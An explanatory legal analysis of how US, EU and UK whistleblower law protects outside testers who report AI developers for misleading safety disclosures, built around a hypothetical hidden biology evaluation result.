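Securities fraud requires a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, in connection with buying or selling securities. The speaker must have intended to deceive or, in most courts, been reckless. Silence alone is usually not enough. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), but that a half-truth can. A developer that publishes only its reassuring biology results may therefore have told a half-truth, while one that publishes no biology results has omitted something.

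This category became more important on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Once the public can trade a company's shares, a misleading system card can affect what thousands of investors pay for them. The anti-fraud rule also covers private share sales, which OpenAI has used to raise money.

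A safety result doesn't automatically matter to investors, but it might if it was likely to delay a major model. Anthropic, for example, needs its models on sale to meet its spending commitments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts these at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

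The False Claims Act covers people who knowingly seek government money through a falsehood that is material to the government's decision to pay. Suppose a federal contract requires a developer to disclose every test in which its model crossed a danger threshold, and the developer hides one and sends the invoice. A tester who knew about the hidden test might have a case to report. The Act doesn't apply without a federal payment, even if the developer lied to a regulator.

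Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) illustrates this kind of fraud with "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. But the cases it cites, which the Securities and Exchange Commission brought against two investment advisers, were about misleading investors, so they illustrate securities law better than the False Claims Act.

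Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even when no money changes hands. This could apply to a developer that gave a federal testing body false results.

Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a deceptive trade practice is a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove intent. The difficulty is showing that the claim or omission mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a chatbot may well care whether it gives false drug doses, but few customers would choose a different model because this one can provide dangerous information about pathogens. States have similar laws, and California relied partly on its own in the November suit against OpenAI.

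Consumer law can also apply to a voluntary promise. The White House accord that the heads of six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so ignoring it isn't a violation in itself. But a company that ignored the accord while advertising its compliance to customers would be easier to accuse of deception.

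### The four observations in each category

The table shows when each of the four observations would fit. The two categories from S.1792 would apply only if Congress passed the bill.

| Category | Selective reporting | Understated capability | Misleading a regulator | Release despite a flagged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement (SB 53) | Yes, if the gap gives a false picture of catastrophic risk | Only if the developer presents the score as the model's real limit | Yes, if the subject is catastrophic risk or the framework | Only if the developer misdescribes the risk or its safeguards |
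| Breach of framework (SB 53) | If the framework promised to report the result | If the framework promised a stronger test | If the framework promised the regulator that information | If a promised safeguard or review is missing |
| Danger from catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Only if the missing result reveals such a danger | Only if there is other evidence of the danger | Only if the hidden facts reveal such a danger | Yes, if the danger is large enough and on the list |
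| AI violation (S.1792) | If it breaks federal law or hides a neglected danger | Rarely | Yes, if the developer lied to a federal agency | Yes, if the response to the danger was inadequate |
| AI security vulnerability (S.1792) | No | No | No | No |
| Securities fraud | If it misled investors about something important | If the developer knew the score was too low and used it to reassure investors | Only if investors were misled too | Not if investors knew the risk |
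| False claim to government | If a federal payment depended on the results | If the contract required a proper test | If the lie helped to secure a federal payment | If the contract forbade such a release |
| Deceptive trade practice | If it was likely to affect customers' choices | If customers relied on the score | Only if customers were misled too | Only if the developer misled customers about the risk |

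A test that predictably understates capability is the hardest observation to classify as reportable wrongdoing, because a weak test is rarely illegal in itself. SB 53 doesn't set a number of attempts or require testing a version that doesn't refuse. The legal problem begins when the developer uses the result. If a card gives only the 36% score of the earlier model that refused many of its tasks, and concludes that the model lacks the ability, the developer has made a statement about catastrophic risk that it had reason to know was unsound.

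A tester who criticises only the test may therefore have nothing reportable, even if every criticism is right. The tester should also compare the test with the claims the developer based on it, and with any testing standard promised in the framework.

A developer that discloses a grave danger, follows its framework and releases the model anyway may have broken no law. Section 1102.5 would then not help a whistleblower, and neither would the laws against deception, since nobody was deceived. The danger could still be reportable under SB 53. For example, a person who believed that the monitoring weakness OpenAI disclosed in GPT-6 Astra put more than 50 lives at risk could report the danger without accusing OpenAI of hiding it.

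It's unclear what the authority would do with that report. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law.

### A case: the missing biology result

Suppose a large developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves more than half of 40 tasks in planning biological experiments. An outside tester, using a version without refusals, finds that the model solves 31 of them, or 78%. Assuming the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% would do that well by luck only about once in 2,900 tests. The tester emails the result to the head of safety nine days before the release. The system card then states that outside experts tested the model and "found no major concerns in biology".

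The category that fits best is a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Whether the statement is misleading depends on whether the tester's result would have changed a reader's conclusion, and here the result crosses the developer's own threshold. The developer's defence depends on what it knew and did. The sentence in the card might have been reasonable if staff had checked the test and found that the model had seen 20 of the tasks in training, but a claim about what the experts found is hard to defend if nobody opened the email.

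If the card had not mentioned outside experts, the tester would have to rely on the duty to summarise assessments. Whether that duty covered the outside test would depend on whether the developer treated it as part of its assessment under the framework or as an informal extra. A tester can find this out by asking in writing before the work begins.

Whether the developer breached the framework depends instead on what the framework requires once a model crosses the threshold. If it requires a filter for biological content and the developer released the model without one, the case for a breach is strong. If the filter is in place, there may be no breach, even though the card is misleading.

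The tester's report might not qualify under the danger category in this case, because the tester measured a version without refusals, while the public gets one with safeguards. Unless someone can get past those safeguards, the released model may not pose a substantial danger. The same test result would be much better evidence of danger if the developer had published the model's weights, because anyone could then train the refusals away. Even then, the tester would have to show that the model's help went beyond what is already public and could contribute to an attack on the required scale.

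An AI violation under the federal bill would depend mainly on whether the developer had responded adequately to the email. The security category does not apply, because nobody could steal anything as a result. Securities fraud would require investors to whom the result mattered, and the False Claims Act would require a federal contract that made payment depend on it. A tester who knows only what is in the email and the card has no evidence of such investors or such a contract.

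### How sure does the tester have to be?

A whistleblower can be protected even if the report turns out to be wrong. SB 53 and section 1102.5 require "reasonable cause to believe", and S.1792 a reasonable belief. American courts usually ask whether the person sincerely believed the report and whether someone with the same knowledge and training could have believed it.

In the biology case, the tester might report that the developer falsified the card, when the quoted sentence actually referred to a later version of the model that other experts had tested. The mistake would be reasonable if the developer never mentioned that version, but not if the card mentioned it in the same paragraph. The tester's training can also count against them, because a court may expect someone who tests models for a living to know that two checkpoints can give different scores.

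The tester's belief also has to fit a category of wrongdoing that the law recognises. Someone who thinks a release was irresponsible doubts the developer's judgement, but doesn't necessarily believe that the developer broke a law. The tester should be able to point to the misleading sentence, the promise the developer broke, or the danger and how it could come about.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on serious risks. A report through this channel needs only good faith, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could report a vague worry in good faith, lose their anonymity and suffer retaliation, but have no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation if the worry fell short of reasonable cause.

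### What may change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. That would have made a missing test record reportable in itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended text may not include the record-keeping duty, so a tester would need to check before relying on it.

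S.1792 has been with the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee since May 2025. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, has support from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Legal 500 reports that in late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version has not had a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

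If neither chamber acts before this Congress ends on 3 January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If the bill is reintroduced, its drafters could also remove the disputed phrase.

Other proposals could change what counts as a violation without mentioning whistleblowers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet government safety standards, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Under either act, some dangerous releases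 that are now legal would become illegal. A tester who warned about such a release could then be reporting a violation of federal law, and would not have to estimate how many people the release might kill.

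## Does American law protect a tester who does not work for the developer?

If the tester in the biology case reports the misleading system card to California's Attorney General, both the testing organisation that employs them and the developer they reported could punish them. For an ordinary whistleblower, the employer and the company reported are the same. American whistleblower law mostly restrains employers, so it often protects an outside tester from the testing organisation but rarely from the developer.

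### What counts as retaliation

The people a law protects make up its personal scope, but a law also has to cover the kind of harm they face.

| Harm to the tester | Who causes it | Is it retaliation under a typical whistleblower law? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal or demotion | Testing organisation | Yes |
| Pressure on the testing organisation to remove the tester | Developer | Any dismissal that follows can be, but the pressure itself usually isn't |
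| Loss of access to unreleased models | Developer | Only if the developer counts as the tester's employer |
| Loss of a contract | Developer | Usually not, because the loss falls on the organisation |
| A lawsuit | Developer | Only if the developer counts as the tester's employer |

For a tester, losing access to a developer's models can be as serious as losing money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it can't test unreleased models unless developers let it.

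*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, cites earlier research finding that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who expose safety flaws. The companies' terms of service often prohibit such research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing. This evidence is mainly about researchers who test public products uninvited. An invited tester has the developer's permission but also has more access to lose.

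A developer's pressure on the testing organisation may be the hardest harm to prove. A manager at the developer might tell the organisation's director that the team is welcome back without one particular tester. If the director then dismisses that tester for making a report, the testing organisation has retaliated. The tester might also sue the developer for interfering with their job. But most American employers can dismiss staff at any time, and in California, staff employed on those terms generally have to show that the developer's interference was unlawful for some separate reason.

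A few protections don't depend on employment. California's anti-SLAPP law, for example, lets anyone sued for reporting something to the authorities ask a court to dismiss the suit early if it is weak. A suit for breaking a confidentiality agreement raises further questions.

### SB 53 and the contractors it left out

Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI points out that it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. Read broadly, the term could include anyone who works on information security or, read narrowly, only part of the safety team.

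The law protects only employees in narrow safety roles when they report dangers, but its protection for reporting violations is not limited to those roles. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, describes the narrower limit as applying to the whole law. Neither protection covers an outside tester against the developer.

An earlier version of the bill came closer to protecting outside testers. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a clause on organisations that help a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, separate from the protections for a large developer's employees and contractors. The clause would have barred the developer from using a contract or policy to stop such an organisation, or its employees, from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill to the Attorney General,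 a federal authority or the developer itself.

Legislators removed these protections from the bill in early September. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch regret that the bill lost its whistleblower protections for outside evaluators at the last minute, but the lost clause was weaker than that phrase suggests. According to the committee's summary, it would have stopped developers from silencing outside testers but not from retaliating against them. A tester could have reported a developer despite a confidentiality agreement, and the developer could then have cut off all the tester's access.

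The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It adds that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments appeared only late the previous week. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the reason for the late changes, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details. His office would not name the people and organisations involved.

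Some contractors may still be protected. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. This is plausible under California's general test for employment, where a person paid for services counts as an employee unless the hiring company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business of the same kind. The test has exceptions, including some for professional services. But a freelancer who has spent two years attacking one developer's models would have a reasonable case, since testing models is part of that developer's usual business.

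The argument is much weaker for the six METR evaluators at Anthropic. Their work is credible because they are independent of Anthropic, but that independence also makes it hard to call them Anthropic's employees.

Section 1102.5 can also protect the staff of a testing organisation in California against their own employer, because the violation they report doesn't have to be the employer's. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S.* (2015), a California appeal court upheld a verdict for a dental hygienist whose employer had dismissed her after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. By the same reasoning, METR could not lawfully dismiss an employee for telling the Attorney General that a developer had broken SB 53. METR's staff would not have the same protection if they reported a danger that broke no law, because SB 53 bars only frontier developers from retaliating against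 staff who report dangers.

### The gap in the federal bill

S.1792, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Its term "covered individual" *includes* these groups, so a lawyer might argue that it could include others. But the bill's definition of an employer is harder to interpret broadly. An employer is someone who pays "any compensation" to a covered individual in exchange for that individual's work.

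A freelancer whom the developer pays directly would therefore be protected against retaliation by the developer. An employee of a testing organisation would be protected only against retaliation by that organisation, even if the developer paid it for the test. Free tokens might count as compensation, but the developer normally gives them to the organisation rather than the individual. An unpaid volunteer would have no protection.

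The bill would still give testers some protection, because the AI violation they report need not be their employer's own. A testing organisation could not dismiss a researcher for reporting a developer to Congress or a regulator. This protection would matter most in states with weaker laws than California's.

The bill's rules on internal reports have a less obvious gap. They protect a person who tells their own supervisor, or someone else at their employer with authority to deal with the problem. The tester in the biology case emailed the developer's head of safety, who works for a different company, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect that email. Yet that email is the most sensible first step, since the developer can correct the card or delay the release.

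### The covered-person proposal

Gitau and colleagues propose changing "covered individual" to "covered person". The new term would include anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It would also include organisations, so METR could bring a claim in its own name if a developer cut off its access.

Gitau and colleagues would widen the definition of "employer" to match, so that it includes any entity that can use a written contract to influence the covered person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays them. Without this change, a tester would be covered but could bring a claim only against their own employer. They would also let a covered person go straight to federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department, the bill's usual first step, didn't suit their situation.

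With these changes, the tester in the biology case would qualify because they had used an unreleased model under an agreement. The developer would count as an employer, so the email to its head of safety would probably be a protected internal report.

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover people who lawfully help another covered person make a disclosure. If outside testers were covered persons, a developer's employee who helped a tester prepare a report to a regulator could also be protected, but casual conversation with a tester would not be enough.

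The bill's wording may still leave gaps for outside testers. It forbids discrimination in the "terms and conditions" of someone's employment or contract work, and a developer that closed a tester's account could argue that access to a model isn't covered. The main remedies are reinstatement and double back pay, which are little use to someone who never had a job at the developer, and an unpaid tester would have no back pay to recover. Compensatory damages or an order to restore access would be more useful. The bill allows "any other appropriate remedy", but naming the withdrawal of access as a form of retaliation would be safer.

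Koch helped write the proposal, the article with Ganz and LawAI's analysis of SB 53, so they are not three independent opinions that testers need more protection. But the gap in protection is clear from the text of the bill.

### Could protection reduce access?

The most serious objection to protecting outside testers is that developers would let fewer of them in. Outside testing is largely voluntary, and developers have a reason to turn away testers they couldn't later drop without legal risk.

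Another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals would make this problem worse. They want courts to presume retaliation if an employer acts against a whistleblower within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. That makes sense for permanent employees, but a pre-deployment test may last only a week, and the developer may choose different testers for its next model two months later. A tester who had made a report in the meantime could claim that this choice was retaliation, and the developer would have to show that it wasn't.

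A developer that had fixed its rotation of testers in advance could probably do this easily, while one that chose testers informally would find it harder. Congress could protect only the access the developer had already promised, leaving the developer free to choose new testers each time. But the developer could then punish a whistleblower by never inviting them back.

The other objection is to protecting too many people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that more people might then use the protection unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the developers' fear of losing trade secrets, and said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on these points.

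The proposed wording could cover a lot of people. If a developer gave 200 corporate customers early access to a model under a written agreement, and each had 50 users, it might cover 10,000 people, most of whom had never run a safety test. Congress could avoid this by covering only people who receive access to evaluate a model's safety or security, but then an ordinary customer who came across something dangerous would have no protection.

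The trade-secret worry is weaker, because S.1792 protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the whistleblower's own employer, but not to newspapers or competitors. Bommasani and colleagues give a more practical reason for caution, which is that developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for contractors and third parties. They say that wider coverage may bring more accountability but also costs more. The San Francisco Public Press overstates their position when it writes that they recommended protecting all of these groups.

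No study has measured whether protecting outside testers would reduce their access. Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors' workers, and companies in those industries still hire contractors. But AI developers can more easily do without outside testers, because they can release a model without METR, while an airline can't fly without mechanics. The objection that protection would reduce access therefore has some merit while outside testing is voluntary, but it would be much weaker if the law required such tests.

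### How far do the precedents go?

Gitau and colleagues argue that Congress and the courts have repeatedly extended whistleblower protection to people outside the company concerned. Their best-known example is *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), a Supreme Court case about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal.

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees. Lawson and Zang claimed that their employers had punished them for raising concerns about suspected fraud involving the funds. The employers replied that the Act protected only the employees of public companies.

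The Court ruled against the employers, six to three. The Act forbids a public company's contractors to retaliate against "an employee". A contractor usually has no power over the public company's staff, so the majority concluded that the Act must also protect the contractor's own employees. It noted that outside professionals had been able to see the fraud at Enron, and that Congress had wanted such people to speak up. The dissent worried that this reading could reach too far, for example by letting a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

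*Lawson* could already help some AI testers. If a developer is publicly traded, an American firm that tests its models under contract could not lawfully dismiss an employee for reporting that the developer had deceived investors about a safety result. The protection is less clear if the testing organisation is an unpaid partner, because it may not be a "contractor". Gitau and colleagues blur this point by calling the testing organisation a contractor of the developer after describing the relationship as a partnership rather than a paid contract.

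But Lawson and Zang sued their own employers, so the case didn't settle whether a contractor's employee can bring a claim against the public company. The Labor Department's rules under Sarbanes-Oxley define an employee more broadly, to include someone whose employment a covered company could affect. A tester might use this definition against a public developer that pressed a testing organisation to dismiss them, although courts don't have to accept the department's reading. The Act would not protect a tester who reported a grave danger unrelated to fraud or securities rules.

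The Act's history supports the general argument better than the facts of *Lawson* do. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress responded in 2010 by extending the law to subsidiaries and affiliates. If Congress passes S.1792 with a narrow definition of an employer, it may have to make a similar correction later.

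Their other main example, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients when they report certain abuses of federal money, violations of law related to a federal contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A researcher whose testing organisation has a federal grant could therefore be protected from retaliation by that organisation after reporting a dangerous model to Congress, and might not need to show that the developer had broken any law.

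An organisation that receives no federal money would be outside the statute. Testing a model for a developer that sells to the government doesn't bring a tester under it unless the test is part of the government contract. The person also needs an employer somewhere in the chain of federal funding, and the remedies are against that employer. Gitau and colleagues are therefore only partly right to see the statute as a model for protection that follows the work rather than the formal job.

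Under section 4712, a contractor generally can't excuse a reprisal by showing that a government official asked for it. A similar rule for AI would stop a testing organisation from defending a dismissal by saying that the developer had requested it, but it would not punish the developer for asking.

The False Claims Act protects any "employee, contractor, or agent" who tries to stop fraud against the government. In 2009 Congress added contractors and agents and removed wording that had limited the protection to retaliation by an employer. A freelance tester whom a developer hired directly would have a good claim to be a contractor. A METR employee would find it harder to qualify, because the Act still refers to the terms and conditions of employment, and courts have often looked for something like a working relationship between the parties.

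Gitau and colleagues also cite the False Claims Act as a precedent for the word "person". The Act lets a "person" sue over fraud on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered, so an outside tester could bring a case without having worked for the developer. But the right to sue over a fraud is different from protection against retaliation for reporting it.

The federal law that protects the widest range of people is a criminal provision. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The victim doesn't have to work for the offender, and retaliation includes interfering with someone's livelihood. The statute could apply if a tester told the FBI that a developer had lied to a federal agency, and the developer had the tester fired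 in revenge. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and Gitau and colleagues note that the statute doesn't cover reports to Congress.

California's health care law fits the tester's problem more closely than any of these. The San Francisco Public Press mentions it because it protects patients as well as workers, but it also protects doctors who treat patients at a hospital without being its employees. The law treats an unfavourable change to these doctors' "privileges", or permission to practise at the hospital, as a possible form of retaliation. In *Fahlen v. Sutter Central Valley Hospitals* (2014), the state's Supreme Court allowed a kidney specialist to sue a hospital that had refused to renew his privileges after he complained about patient care.

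A tester's access to an unreleased model is much like a doctor's hospital privileges. The health care law shows that a legislature can forbid a company to punish an outsider by taking away access, though it doesn't apply to AI testers. It presumes retaliation if the hospital acts against the doctor within 120 days of a complaint, which is longer than the period Gitau and colleagues want. But a hospital needs doctors more than a developer needs outside testers, so the fear of losing access is still a stronger objection in AI.

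### Other states, and laws about auditors

New York and California protect different sets of testers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law, rather than special rules in the RAISE Act, to protect AI workers. That law covers many independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. A freelancer whom a developer hires to test a model is therefore better protected in New York than in California.

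An employee of a testing organisation may have less protection in New York, where the law covers reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". If a METR employee reports a developer's conduct, that conduct isn't METR's, so the law may not protect the employee even from retaliation by METR.

Laws that require outside audits could change the tester's position, because developers couldn't respond to whistleblower protection by refusing all outside testers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators cut that requirement in the same round of amendments that removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Even a developer required to hire an auditor could replace one who reported it with a more agreeable one.

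Anyone relying on Illinois's SB 315, or on California's SB 813 or AB 1405, should therefore check whether the final text protects auditors from the developers they examine. A clause that stops an audit firm from punishing its own staff is useful, but it doesn't stop a developer from dropping the firm. A duty to report serious findings doesn't protect auditors either, since an auditor could obey it and still lose the client.

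## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same tester?

Suppose the tester in the biology case works for a nonprofit in Paris instead of California, and the developer is still American. Most American whistleblower laws would protect the tester only against the nonprofit. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn about a breach through their work, even if the breach happened at another organisation. British law falls somewhere between the two.

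### How the Directive applies to AI

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and consumer protection. An annex lists the laws, and according to a 2019 note from the Council of the European Union, that list is exhaustive. The EU added the Digital Markets Act to the annex when it passed that law in 2022. For the AI Act, it put a provision in the Act itself. This single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

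Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Amendments known as the omnibus had come into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Article 87 or the general date. A tester who has heard that the EU delayed its AI rules might wrongly think the protection isn't in force yet.

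A directive works through national laws, which vary. Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AIWI) write that every member state had formally adopted the Directive by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several national versions. A country whose whistleblower law lists the statutes it covers may still have to add the AI Act. Until it does, a tester there would have to persuade a court that Article 87 is enough. The tester in Paris is better protected, because French law covers reports of any violation of EU law. It also covers reports of threats to the general interest, so a tester can be protected for reporting a danger even if the developer has broken no rule.

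### Does an unpaid testing partner qualify?

Article 4 of the Directive protects, among others, employees, the self-employed, volunteers, and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. If a developer pays an organisation to test its models, the organisation's staff clearly belong to the last group. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, so a developer could argue that METR is neither its contractor nor its supplier.

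That argument would probably fail under the Directive. Alex Cotoia, co-author of a legal primer on it, explains that a worker is someone who performs services under another person's direction in return for pay. METR's staff qualify because METR pays them. The Directive covers information about breaches at their employer or at "another organisation" with which they had contact through their work. An unpaid volunteer at a testing organisation is a harder case. The Directive mentions volunteers, but a developer might argue that this means only the developer's own volunteers.

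The ban on retaliation also applies to parties other than employers. It covers any act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm. The examples include loss of business, industry-wide blacklisting and early cancellation of a contract for services. Closing a tester's account isn't among them, but it fits the definition. The protection also extends to organisations the whistleblower works for, so the Paris nonprofit could bring its own claim if the developer cut off its access. The American proposal on "covered persons" would have Congress do much the same.

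A tester who sues has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation, and whoever took the harmful measure has to justify it. The Directive sets no time limit on this presumption, while the American proposal sets one of 90 days. However, the presumption applies to harm that "the reporting person" suffered, so if the developer closes the nonprofit's account, the nonprofit might have to prove that the motive was retaliation.

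The Directive also has a gap found in the American bill. A company must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers but can choose whether to let outsiders use it, so the tester's email to the developer's head of safety may not count as a protected report. The tester can get around this by also reporting to an authority, which the Directive allows without an internal report first.

### What the AI Act requires of a test

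The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

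The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

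The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Signatories promise to elicit a model's capabilities well enough to minimise the risk of understating them, and at least as well as a realistic misuser could. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified after a proper search. The second promise weakens the objection that protecting testers would lead developers to shut them all out, although signatories can still choose which ones to invite.

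The Code is less precise about how much access those evaluators should get. It calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues note can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They think these correspond to three levels of access, from sending prompts and reading answers to full access to the model's internal workings. A developer that offers only the first level can therefore claim to have kept its promise.

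Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or up to 15 business days later in some circumstances. It contains the developer's reasons for the release, the results of its evaluations, random samples of the model's answers, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also describe the access and resources those evaluators had, unless the developer arranges for the evaluators to give the AI Office that information directly.

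The Code's wording on retaliation is weaker. It lists several signs of a healthy "risk culture", one of which is that a developer doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The information must come from work performed for the developer, so a developer could say that an independent tester isn't covered because they work for someone else.

### When one of the four observations is a breach

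| Observation | Duty in the AI Act | What a signatory of the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Document test results and give them to the AI Office on request | Include them in the Model Report |
| Understated capability | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods | Match the elicitation of a realistic misuser |
| Misleading a regulator | Give correct and complete information when the AI Office asks for it | Describe the tests and risks accurately without waiting to be asked |
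| Release despite a flagged risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Release only if the risks are acceptable under its own criteria |

The second row shows the largest difference from American law, because a weak test can itself breach the AI Act. Take the earlier model that refused 40% of its tasks and scored 36%. If the developer had a version that didn't refuse and left it untested, a tester could argue that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art, regardless of how the developer reported the score in the system card. "State of the art" is vague, but the AI Office has experts to help it decide what qualifies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists supports the office's enforcement work.

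Selective reporting is less likely to be a breach if the developer withholds results only from the public. The Act doesn't require a developer to publish every result, so a system card could lawfully omit the biology result if the AI Office had it. A card that misled customers might still break consumer law, which the Directive also covers.

The Directive counts an act as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule, even if the act is technically lawful. Suppose the developer in the five-run example relabels the four higher-scoring runs as debugging and sends the AI Office only the one that scored 22%. Its documents might be formally complete, but a tester could report that the relabelling defeats their purpose.

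A risky release can be a breach even if it threatens fewer than 50 lives, but the tester needs grounds to believe that the developer failed to assess the risk or reduce it enough. As in California, it isn't enough to disagree with a judgement that the developer made carefully and disclosed to the authority.

Timing also matters, because the Act doesn't apply to testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. A poor test in March may therefore break no rule if the developer can still run a better one before a June launch. But the Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a tester who knows that the launch is nine days away and that no better test is planned could report the expected breach in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission takes a broader view and treats the developer's duties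 as starting with the main training run. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether a report would qualify if the risk came only from a developer's internal use of a model.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A developer that hasn't signed still has every duty in the Act and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. A tester can't accuse it of failing to send a Model Report, but can use the Code as evidence of what a competent evaluation looks like.

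Even a signatory that breaks the Code doesn't automatically infringe the Act. The omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and following one doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer has complied with the Act. A tester's report should therefore name the duty in the Act that the developer seems to have broken and cite the Code's promise as supporting evidence.

### The AI Office's channel

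The AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people "professionally connected" to the providers that the office supervises. That wording is broad enough to cover an outside tester, paid or unpaid. Testers can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while answering questions through a secure inbox.

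eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the timetable. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and to report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. AIWI, which gave the AI Office advice on the channel's policies, calls it the first of its kind in the world but says it can't verify the protections in practice.

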